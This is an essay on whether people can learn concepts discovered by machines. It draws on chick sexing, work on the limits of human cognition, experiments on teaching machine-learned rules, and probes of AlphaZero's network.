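Chick sexing is philosophers' favourite example of a skill that nobody can explain. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males at hatching, weeks before the males look like cockerels, because feeding the males wastes money. Farmers had kept poultry for millennia before specialists in Japan found a way to do this in the 1920s. The sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for around half a second.

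Many chick sexers cannot say how they tell males from females. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference in a published set of photographs. He had failed, as had colleagues who studied the same pictures.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched this contrast, and Carlson agreed that it told the sexes apart.

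They then tested the contrast on 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted 18 photographs, nine of each sex, without learning which answers were right. About half of them then spent a minute with an instruction sheet that explained where to find the bead and included two sketches of each sex. It described male beads as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female beads as flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. These novices then sorted the same photographs again in a new order. Biederman and Shiffrar also gave the test to five professional sexers, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years.

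| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices without the sheet | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between how hard novices and professionals found each one rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This was higher than the correlation of 0.57 between the two parts of the professional group. These figures are rough because there were so few professionals, but they suggest that the novices had learned to use much the same cue.

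The professionals scored 72% on the photographs, compared with 98% at work, partly because the photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighted by how common each type is in ordinary flocks, the scores become 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. At work, professionals can also squeeze a live chick's bead to see how its shape changes. In one photograph of a female, the camera angle made a hollow bead look round, and all five professionals got it wrong.

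Biederman and Shiffrar did not claim that a minute of reading is enough to make someone a chick sexer. Their novices had never held a chick, and handling one without hurting it is a separate skill. The sexers said they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and between two and six years to reach their best. They spent much of this time on rare types, of which one sexer counted 45 for each sex and another had heard of more than a thousand. The two groups of novices also came from different universities, so the comparison between them is less reliable than it would have been with random assignment. The sheet included sketches, so the experiment did not test words alone.

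Even so, a large part of the skill was unnamed but not tacit. None of the sexers remembered seeing a diagram like the ones on the sheet. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, which is how people have to learn a tacit concept, and this worked well enough that nobody needed a better method. In Collins's terms the knowledge was relational, because a sentence and a sketch could convey it even though the sexers did not know what the sentence was.

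Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example, telling NATO tanks from those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance of the Cold War. Few people who have seen military parades on television can do this. Yet one rule is enough to sort the seven tanks in their drawing: if the back of the turret is completely curved, the tank is from the Warsaw Pact.

Horsey argues from such cases that experts always rely on separate cues, even when they feel that they see the whole at once and cannot observe the process. He compares this with reading, where fluent readers feel that they take in whole words. When experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", many people said yes, so they must have been turning the letters into sounds and hearing "rose". Horsey also tells of birdwatchers who could not identify a distant wader by its "jizz", their word for a bird's overall look, because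 it had lost its tail, though it was a very common species. On this view, novices fail because nothing directs their attention to the right cue.

The argument works for beads and turrets, where one visible feature largely determines the category, and for letters, which are separate by design. It is less convincing for striped patches whose category depends on a balance between width and tilt, or for a faint texture spread across a whole breast. Even if someone directed a novice's attention to exactly the right place in such cases, the novice would still have to learn how much of each feature is enough.

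### Examples that teach what words do not

Researchers can see what words leave out by giving newcomers a description before they practise. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) taught 90 people with no medical training to grade the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images, on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants read a plain explanation, studied one annotated image and saw examples of four grades. They then graded 50 livers without feedback, practised on 400 with feedback, and graded 50 more. Their average error fell by about 0.7 of a grade but was still nearly half a grade larger than experts'. Most of the improvement came in the first of four sessions.

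So practice taught these people something the explanation had not. But the explanation was deliberately basic, and nobody had worked on it the way Biederman and Shiffrar worked on theirs. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the scale.

Feedback can teach people distinctions they are hardly aware of. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023) trained 20 students for about 45 minutes to sort microscope images of skin into normal tissue and four kinds of disease. After each answer, the students saw the correct category and the location of any disease. They then judged half-second views as normal or abnormal with a d′ of 1.06, where 0 is chance, and did about as well on new images as on familiar ones. On the 45% of trials where they said they were guessing, d′ was still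 0.68.

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 people without medical training had even less help. Over nine sessions, they were told only whether each mammogram was normal or abnormal. Nine of them improved steadily, even on mammograms with no visible lesion, but much of the gain was gone a week later. Radiologists' skill at judging mammograms from a glimpse correlates with how many cases they read in a year, not with their years of experience, so it too may need constant practice.

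A concept is tacit if examples with feedback teach it and words alone do not. The signal in mammograms meets the first condition, at least weakly, as does the sex of a patient in photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists have learned to judge through practice. The second condition is much harder to establish, because when one description fails, another might still succeed and show that the concept was merely unnamed. North American hatcheries had been training chick sexers on live birds for about fifty years when Biederman and Shiffrar wrote their instruction sheet, and until then every failed attempt to explain the skill would have counted as evidence that it was tacit.

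## Could there be structure that no human can grasp?

When people fail to learn a concept, they may have lacked only time, a good notation or the right instrument, as the chick sexers lacked a sketch. Experiments can show that a concept is inaccessible in practice to a particular group with the time and aids it has now. They can't settle whether a concept is inaccessible in principle, because that claim also covers tools nobody has invented yet. The case for it comes mostly from philosophers. People often cite practical limits as evidence of limits in principle, while others argue that nothing is out of reach in principle and then play down the practical limits.

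### Four variables at once

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) measured how many interacting variables people can handle in their heads. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose tasters give fresh chocolate cake 6 points and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. Freshness adds 1 point for chocolate and 4 for carrot, so the interaction between freshness and flavour is 4 − 1 = 3. If this number changes when the cakes have icing, three variables interact. If the size of that change depends on a further variable, four interact.

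The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading such data. They saw bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and had to complete a verbal description to match each graph. To control for the possibility that harder problems simply contained more to read, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two two-way interactions, which need the same eight bars, and one four-way interaction with two three-way ones. Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and one said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance.

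The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit. This fits other estimates of what people can hold in mind, such as the three to five meaningful items that *The Magical Mystery Four* gives for young adults. An earlier paper, *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998), called the limit of four related terms a soft one, because people get around it by splitting a task into steps or packing several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates distance to time but which a driver can read off a dial as a single quantity. However, the driver cannot work out from the dial alone how speed would change if the same trip took twice as long.

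Preparation also makes some difference. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) found that students learned about statistical interactions better after a warm-up in which they completed analogies between distant subjects, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to food".

All these results concern people working in their heads. In a press release, University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford went further and said that people could not understand the world if it had five dimensions instead of three. This doesn't follow. There is a simple recipe for the size of an interaction between any number of two-valued variables. Call one value of each variable "0" and the other "1", add up the bars with an even number of 1s, and subtract the bars with an odd number. With fresh and chocolate as 0, the cakes give

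6 + 4 − 5 − 8 = −3

which is the same 3 as before, apart from the sign. A five-way interaction has 32 bars, and anyone with a pencil can add and subtract 32 numbers. Mathematicians likewise work with spaces of any number of dimensions. The experiment shows how much people can take in at once, which matters a great deal to a firefighter or a pilot, but it doesn't show what they can work out on paper.

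### Minds with a ceiling

The best-known argument that human understanding has limits in principle comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though that property is real. McGinn sees no reason to expect human minds, which are also products of biology, to be able to grasp every property.

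McGinn's own candidate is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain would not reveal the property either, McGinn thinks, because we perceive only things laid out in space, and no spatial property could explain an experience. Scientists do form concepts of things they cannot perceive, usually by extending their concepts of things they can. They arrived at molecules, for example, by imagining much smaller objects of a familiar kind. McGinn argues that no such extension leads from brain tissue to experience. He adds that being much more intelligent would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts in the same way. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of his later book in the London Review of Books, sums up his position as the view that we are either not smart enough for the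 problem or "smart in the wrong way".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had reached a similar conclusion, which he called epistemic boundedness, though he did not identify any particular problem as beyond human understanding. *Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) starts from the premise that anything able to learn, unlike a brick, must have some built-in structure. According to the reconstruction of his argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014), this structure limits which beliefs a mind can hold, so some important truths must lie beyond human minds. Fodor also believed that people build all their concepts from an innate stock, and he saw no guarantee that this stock contains what a true science would need.

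The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot, though he does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between the two. He compares the human capacity for science with the capacity for language. In his view, the equipment that lets children learn human grammars easily also keeps them from learning other possible grammars naturally. He expects the capacity for science to likewise put some theories within human reach and others outside it.

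In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. These people could talk and know a good deal about the world, but they could not understand general relativity. It would still be true, although nobody there could conceive of it, and we may be in the same position with other truths.

Research on children gives the analogy some support. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things at a time, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. Since young adults can relate only one more thing than five-year-olds by this measure, a mind that could relate eight might understand things that people never will. But adults also understand much of what they do because writing and mathematics let them handle more than four variables. The analogy leaves open whether Nagel's nine-year-olds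 could use such tools as effectively.

Together these arguments make a good case that there could be limits in principle to what people can understand, but they don't show that any particular thing lies beyond those limits. McGinn calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and his positive argument depends on features peculiar to consciousness, so it gives no reason to think that people are unable in principle to understand what a Go program has learned. If anything, his later work suggests that they could. There he proposed that people understand a thing by breaking it into simple elements that combine according to rules, and that consciousness can't readily be broken down this way. An artificial neural network does consist of such elements, and people fail to understand it because there are so many of them.

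### Replies from translation, universality and tools

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) challenges the idea that a set of concepts could be wholly alien to ours. Davidson argued that to credit a creature with concepts, we have to interpret what it says, which means translating it into our language and finding most of it true. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to believe the creature was speaking. He also noted that writers describe supposedly alien ways of thinking in English.

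This is a strong argument against a total gap, but machines and people share a great deal. A Go program and its opponent have the same board, rules and aim, and Davidson accepted that people can make sense of local differences against a shared background. His argument also makes translation the only evidence of concepts, but with a machine there is other evidence, because another program can learn from it before anyone has translated anything. Nagel replies that a Davidson among the permanent nine-year-olds could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that they can conceive of everything.

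The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time, and a person with pencil and paper can do the same. On this view, other minds could surpass human ones only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to increase both. Deutsch regards belief in a qualitative gap as little better than belief in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world is inexplicable.

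Deutsch is right that a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate anything a computer can. But carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. A clerk could work through all of AlphaGo's arithmetic by hand and arrive at move 37 without learning anything about Go. To conclude that people could also understand whatever a computer calculates, Deutsch has to assume that anything a mind or machine can usefully calculate has an explanation people can follow. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about what people could eventually understand, which offers little help to a doctor who has ten minutes to decide whether to trust a machine's diagnosis.

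Vlerick challenges the inference from "the mind has a structure" to "some truths are out of reach". One objection is that limits on how people represent things need not limit what they can represent. For example, one creature might locate a point by two coordinates and another by zooming in through ever smaller squares of a grid, but both can find it equally precisely. Similarly, a bat locates a fly by echo and a frog by sight.

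Vlerick's other objection is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge what people can understand by what the mind can do without tools such as mathematics. Immanuel Kant thought that the human mind could only conceive of space and time as independent and absolute, yet Albert Einstein came to conceive of them differently with the help of mathematics and other people's work. Proving that people can never understand something would require showing that no possible tool could help, and nobody in Aristotle's time could have listed the tools that Einstein would use. Vlerick concludes that there may be things people can never understand, but that nobody has established this.

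Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, add that "understanding" can mean having a true theory of something or feeling that a theory makes intuitive sense. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which may never make intuitive sense to anyone, but physicists can still use its equations to predict the behaviour of particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn concludes that people could never find the true theory of consciousness, when he has shown at most that it would not feel satisfying. They too concede that some things may be beyond human minds.

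If a concept is accessible when people can learn to use it, then the quantum concept is accessible, however strange it feels. By the same standard, being baffled by a machine's concept is not evidence that the concept is inaccessible. For example, a grandmaster may find a strategy from a chess program ugly and still learn to win with it.

The weak point in Vlerick's case is that two ways of representing the same thing can differ enormously in length. His example doesn't show this, because coordinates and grid squares are about equally convenient. A truth that one kind of mind can state in a sentence might take another kind a library of books, so the second mind could represent it in principle but couldn't use it.

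### The length of a rule

Psychologists have measured how much a rule's length affects learning. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked 215 people to learn species of imaginary amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four features, each with two values, such as a large or small nucleus. Participants saw all the members and non-members of a species on one screen for a fixed time (20 seconds if there were four members), then sorted all the amoebas one by one.

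Feldman measured the length of a rule by writing it as briefly as possible with only "and", "or" and "not", then counting how many times it mentions a feature. "Large, or small and dark" mentions three, but it means the same as "large or dark", which mentions two. With three features and four members, there are six basic types of rule, and psychologists had known since 1961 how they rank in difficulty. The shortest formulas for the six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match that ranking, including the three-way tie in the middle.

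He then tested 41 types of rule in six families and found that people sorted less accurately as the shortest formula for the rule grew longer. They also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled "examples". Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. In a commentary, *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond simple yes-or-no features. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested a wide range of categories in two dimensions, some of them highly irregular, and again found that description length predicted performance well.

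The hardest of the six types, with a length of 10, is a rule that most people would find simple in another setting. If the features are three switches, the rule is "an even number of switches are on", which anyone who can count can apply. Feldman's participants had to discover it among amoebas whose features have nothing obvious in common, so nothing prompted them to count.

The formula is long because "and", "or" and "not" are poorly suited to expressing evenness. If a row of switches is split into two groups, the total is even when both groups are even or both are odd, so each group has to appear twice in the formula. The length is 1 for one switch, 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for two, and 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 for three. Continuing this way gives the following lengths.

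| Number of switches | Possible settings | Length of the even-number formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 112 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 448 |

Nobody could hold in mind a formula that mentions switches 448 times, but "count the switches that are on and see whether the total is even" takes a few seconds to follow and is the same instruction for 20 switches as for three. A mind that had only "and", "or" and "not" might reasonably conclude that the rule was beyond it in practice, when all it lacked was the idea of counting. People who can't grasp a machine's rule may likewise be missing only an idea, without knowing it.

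For other rules, no such idea exists. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 1,048,576 settings of 20 switches and writes down "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The resulting table is also a rule for sorting settings. A person reading one row a second for eight hours a day would need 36 days to read it once. A better notation would almost certainly not help, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. If the table is written as a string of 1,048,576 ones and zeros, each digit saved halves the number of descriptions available. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits, whatever the notation.

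People can use even this rule by looking up answers in the table on a computer, as chess players do with endgame tables. But the rule has no compact structure to understand, so any mind, whether human, machine or alien, would have to store the table. A machine that stores it has a better memory than people, but it doesn't have a concept that they lack.

Someone who has seen a million rows of a coin-toss table also knows nothing about the remaining 48,576. So a network that does well on cases unlike any it was trained on cannot be relying on a rule like that table. It must have found some regularity that can be described without listing every case, though the description could still be far too long for people. Some rules, more complex than "an even number are on" but less complex than the coin-toss table, would take a thousand pages to state. Structure that people cannot learn to use in practice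 is most likely to be found among these rules.

Length alone does not determine whether people can grasp a rule. Medical students learn many thousands of pages because most of medicine divides into parts that they can study one at a time. A thousand-page rule in which every page depended on all the others could not be divided this way. The experiments on interacting variables suggest that people may be unable to grasp such a rule, because they get round their limit of about four variables by splitting a problem up.

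### Eyes, memory and new ideas

Sensory limits are the easiest to overcome. People cannot see acidity, but litmus paper turns red in acid. McGinn agrees that people can form concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as electrons. If an image model uses patterns that human eyes cannot detect, that alone is not evidence of an inaccessible concept, because software may be able to make the patterns visible.

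Limits of memory are harder to overcome. Writing lets a person work through a rule without holding all of it in mind, and a computer can do much of the work. But neither makes the rule shorter, and a person who depends on them may be too slow for the task. A radiologist who needed an hour of arithmetic for each mammogram could apply a formula for texture correctly and still be of no use in a screening clinic.

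Some tools also do the sorting for the people who use them. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who finds out which objects are red by asking his wife. Rellihan, a philosopher whom Vlerick cites, concludes that the man has acquired the concept of red. Vlerick prefers to say that he has gained access to red things without gaining a new concept. The difference matters for a superhuman machine. If people may use the machine itself as their aid, none of its concepts is inaccessible, because they can always ask it for the answer. Unless an aid leaves the sorting to people, it is not evidence that they can grasp the concept. A camera that makes ultraviolet markings visible does leave the sorting to the viewer, who still has to tell one pattern from another. The colour-blind man's wife does the sorting for him, and litmus paper does it for a chemist, although the chemist may have other ways of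 understanding what an acid is.

Limits on which concepts people can form would remain even if they could perceive everything relevant and had unlimited paper. McGinn illustrates such limits with an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. That mind could wonder why water boils but never arrive at the idea of a molecule, however much it thought and wrote. Whether any concepts are inaccessible to humans in principle depends on whether human minds have a limit like this. The obvious way to look for one is to take a machine concept that helps with a task, remove the obstacles of eyesight, memory and time as far as possible, and see whether capable people can learn to use it. If they could, the concept would be accessible, but if they couldn't, the reason might be either a limit of human minds or the lack of a mental tool, like counting, that nobody had yet invented.

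## How could one tell which kind of gap a machine concept shows?

Testing whether people can learn a machine's concept is informative only if the machine really uses the concept and people don't already have it. Checks for these two conditions therefore come before any teaching, and later tests sort the remaining concepts into the three kinds of gap.

| Test | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|
| Does the machine use the feature? | There is no concept, only a by-product of the search for one |
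| Is the feature absent from human knowledge? | People already have the concept, or the machine makes new use of known ones |
| Do people improve after seeing examples? | Nothing definite until the last test |
| Can those people teach newcomers by words alone? | The concept is tacit, unless someone finds a better description |
| Does failure persist with more time, better teaching and aids? | The concept was accessible all along |

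A "yes" to the fourth question means that the concept is unnamed, and a "yes" to the fifth means that it is inaccessible in practice to the participants.

### Is there a new concept to learn?

When a network layer has more activations than a researcher has examples, some direction will nearly always separate the examples perfectly, whatever they are. So the researcher first has to test the direction on examples that weren't used to find it. Even if it passes, the network may not use the information it represents. Researchers can check by altering the feature inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. If the output stays the same, the feature probably doesn't help with the task, though the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Kim and colleagues imagine altering features in a language model while questioning it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake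 brain surgery. They add that questions alone are not enough, because models have little insight into why they do well or badly.

The second check is harder, because people can fail at a task without lacking any concept. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people choose ten moves through small networks of linked points, where each move raised or lowered their score. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000. Players who first accepted three losses of 50 could then collect 400 seven times, for a total of 2,650. Of the 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered this strategy. A simple learning program found it in under five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks.

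In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were such programs. Each later player picked someone from the previous generation, copied that player's moves and then tried alone. In 9 of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the fifth and last generation, although the programs had played only in the first. People could easily learn the strategy by copying it, even though almost nobody could find it themselves.

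But losing a little now to gain more later is the idea behind investment. The players lacked evidence that this would work in the game, so the strategy is better described as a new use of a known concept. A stricter check would measure how well a weighted sum of familiar concepts predicts the machine's feature on new cases. If the prediction is almost perfect, people lack only the weights.

### Michie's three grades

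The third test needs a comparison group, because people may learn something from the raw data without the machine's help. The British AI researcher Donald Michie included this comparison in his 1988 definition of three grades of machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a list of rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then do better than people who study the data alone. The grades do not measure skill at the task, and AlphaGo counts only as weak because it produced no rules.

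Muggleton and colleagues also ran the first experimental test of the highest grade, with 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. The students saw facts about invented chemicals and some test results, and had to find the rule for the label "exothermic". A program called Metagol had learned the rule from the same results. Of the 22 students who first tried without help, one found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 on a similar set after reading Metagol's rules.

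Practice could explain some of this gain, but not most of it. The remaining 21 students did an unrelated task first, then read the rules and scored 4.33 at their first attempt.

The chemistry problem was a disguised family tree, and its rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of". Every student already had that concept, yet nearly all of them failed to find it in the examples. So when people fail to learn a concept from examples, it may still be one they have known since childhood.

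In a companion experiment, 78 students read the rules for several disguised family relations. Those who correctly named the relation "ancestor" answered 5.75 of 7 questions correctly on average, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have found the right name because they already understood the relation. Asking students to think of a name before they answered did not raise their scores.

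### Explanations that make learners worse

The effect of a machine's explanation can be written as

effect = accuracy after the explanation − accuracy after self-study

and it can be negative. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, demonstrated this with a game they called the Island Game. It has nine territories, three on each of three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. This is noughts and crosses with the squares rearranged, so that players would not recognise it.

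The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone practised on the same kinds of position and saw the right answers. Half of them also got explanations, in words and pictures, of rules that a program had learned. The explanations helped with positions that a player could win in two moves, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The short rule for these positions is to choose the move that gives you two separate threats to win and leaves your opponent with none. On positions that took three moves to win, people did worse after the explanations than before, a drop that would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The explanations made no difference for one-move wins.

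Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", meaning that people can take it in and that applying it is easier than solving the problem without it. The three-move rule had seven clauses when written out in full. Judging by the strategies they wrote down, the online participants could handle about two clauses and a group of students about four. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces the idea to Michie, who described a "human window" for programs that need neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

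The evidence for harm is limited, since it comes mainly from 29 people and one game, and the student groups in the performance comparison had only seven and two members. Still, the three-move rule is clearly not inaccessible. In an earlier trial with ordinary noughts and crosses, adults already played reasonably well before any teaching. The explanation overloaded people with a rule they could learn in another way.

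The choice of teacher may matter too. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Of 144 participants, 40 had only practice with feedback, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. Overall, the three groups did equally well. Among the 56 people who had done better on the first question, those with the short explanations beat both other groups on circuits. The researchers looked at this subgroup only afterwards, so the result needs repeating. Newer language models may also teach better than those tested.

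Three language models rated machine-written explanations above hand-made ones from two earlier studies, although the hand-made ones had succeeded in teaching people. Two of the three models had also helped to write the machine-written explanations, so they were partly rating their own work. High ratings for an explanation are therefore poor evidence that anyone will learn from it. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for human learners to make experiments faster and cheaper. This use differs from judging, but it would need checking against real learners for the same reason.

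### Predicting the machine's concept

A player who studies a chess program's games and then wins more often may have learned one of its concepts, or may just have had more practice. Kim and colleagues propose measuring learning more directly, by how well a person predicts the machine's concept on new cases. For example, the person judges whether the concept applies to a new chess position, and the researchers compare this answer with the value the machine assigns. If they cannot read the machine's value, they have to rely on performance at the task, such as a player's rating.

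What a good score means depends on the cases in the test. If a concept applies to one position in ten, someone who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time, so the test should contain equal numbers of positions where the concept applies and where it doesn't. A person can also score well by using a familiar concept that overlaps with the new one. If a language model's concept of a good answer matches "long answer" in nine cases out of ten, a person who has learned only to look at length will score 90%. That person's score will fall to 50% if half the test consists of short answers that the model rates highly and long ones that it rates poorly, and the other half of cases where the two concepts agree. Someone who has grasped the model's concept will still do well.

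### Passing it on in words

The fourth test brings in newcomers who have seen no examples. Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, ran a test of this kind with human concepts. They recruited 224 people online and paired them. In each pair, a teacher learned to recognise an invented species from 50 labelled pictures, then described it to a student in a chat window. Both then sorted the same 50 new pictures. Across 50 concepts, students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers.

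Teachers' words also conveyed their own understanding of the concept, including their mistakes. A student's answers differed from their own teacher's on about 11 of the 50 pictures, and from those of other teachers of the same concept on between 13 and 14.

These concepts were unusually easy to put into words because they combined features that have ordinary names, such as "purple petals or thorns". In a few of the cases where students fell far behind, the teacher had missed the obvious word. One teacher described bugs without wings as being like a worm with a straightened body. A weak result on this test can therefore come from a teacher who explains poorly, so researchers should try several teachers.

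Brinkmann and colleagues came close to running the fourth test. In the groups that had started with machines, about 30% to 50% of the players in each later generation wrote down that one should accept losses. But the researchers did not show these notes to the next generation, which learned from demonstrations. The notes look clear enough to work without demonstrations, but nobody has tested this.

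### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers find three features in an image model, and the first two tests show that the model uses all three and that all three are unfamiliar. In the third test, people sort images into two equal groups, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught people | 50% | 50% | 50% |
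| People taught by examples | 80% | 80% | 52% |
| Newcomers taught only by those people's words | 78% | 54% | – |
| Kind of gap | Unnamed | Tacit, so far | Undecided |

The share of the learning that words convey is

(score from words − untaught score) / (score from examples − untaught score)

For feature A, the ratio is 28/30, or 93%. A description helps people nearly as much as the examples do, so they lack only a name for the concept. For feature B, the ratio is 4/30, or 13%, so the concept counts as tacit until someone writes a better description.

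Feature C may still be accessible to people, because one person could have learned it without raising the average much. Suppose 20 people each answered 50 questions. If 19 guessed and scored 50%, and one scored 90%, the average would be (19 × 50 + 90) / 20 = 52%. A person who guesses gets 45 or more out of 50 right about twice in a billion attempts. The person who scored 90% would therefore show that people can grasp the concept, and the researchers should study how that person learned it.

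If all 20 scored close to 52%, the result would be consistent with guessing, since an average over 1,000 guesses is often off by a point or two. But the learners may have failed because they saw 30 examples when they needed 3,000, or because the examples had too many other things in common. They may also have lacked the background, as beginners would for a concept that builds on years of chess experience.

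### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

One person learning a concept proves that it is accessible, but to prove that it is inaccessible, researchers would have to rule out success for every learner, teacher, period of study and aid. Chick sexers worked for decades without the short description that turned out to teach much of their skill. Ai and colleagues showed that explanations can fail, but left open how anyone could establish that something cannot be explained at all.

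For the same reason, the three verdicts are not equally secure. "Unnamed" rests on two successes, "tacit" on one success and one failure, and "inaccessible" only on failures.

Researchers can still make a failure more informative. They can keep teaching until scores stop rising, change the teachers and the examples, and provide aids that reduce the demands on people's eyesight and memory but leave the sorting to them. They can also use exactly the same method to teach a second concept that people are known to be able to learn. If that fails too, the method is at fault. If another program learns the machine's concept from the same examples people failed to learn from, the examples contain the concept. A failure that remains after all these checks is good evidence that the concept is inaccessible in practice to people like those in the experiment.

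### Improvement without the concept

A success proves something only if the learners acquired the concept, and scores can rise for other reasons. The most common is general practice, since people do better on a second test once they are used to the task. The group that has no lessons on the concept should therefore practise for just as long.

Priming is harder to notice. A chess player who has just studied ten surprising moves will look for a surprising move in the next position and find more of the program's choices without knowing what those choices have in common. Researchers can guard against this by teaching a comparison group with equally surprising moves that share no concept. They can also include positions where the obvious move is right.

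Selection distorts the overall picture even when each result is sound. Schut and colleagues kept only those AlphaZero concepts that another program could learn, so we can infer little about the discarded concepts from their grandmasters' progress. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise adjusted their game in pilot experiments. People found the simplest strategies without a machine and could not learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves, so the researchers chose a strategy in between. Their experiment therefore proves that a machine can find things that people miss but can learn, though it does not measure how often this happens.

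## What do superhuman game programs show?

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it reached any human concept in its network without people's help. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many such concepts. Their team included Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

They searched with probes. A probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations, with weights that researchers choose so that the sum predicts a concept, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. Their concepts included 116 that they programmed themselves and the terms for evaluating a position in Stockfish 8, a chess program built on human knowledge. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They did this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during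 a million-step training run.

For many concepts, the probes did badly until about training step 32,000 and then improved quickly. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten of its 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off or fell. Probes of the raw board and of an untrained network did badly, so training had made the concepts readable. The team also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' numbers of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the weight this prediction gave each kind of piece was close to the value that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

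A probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, one Stockfish term scores imbalances between the two sides' pieces. Probes could read it from early layers but not from the last layer that feeds the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. Probes also miss concepts that nobody has listed. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers.

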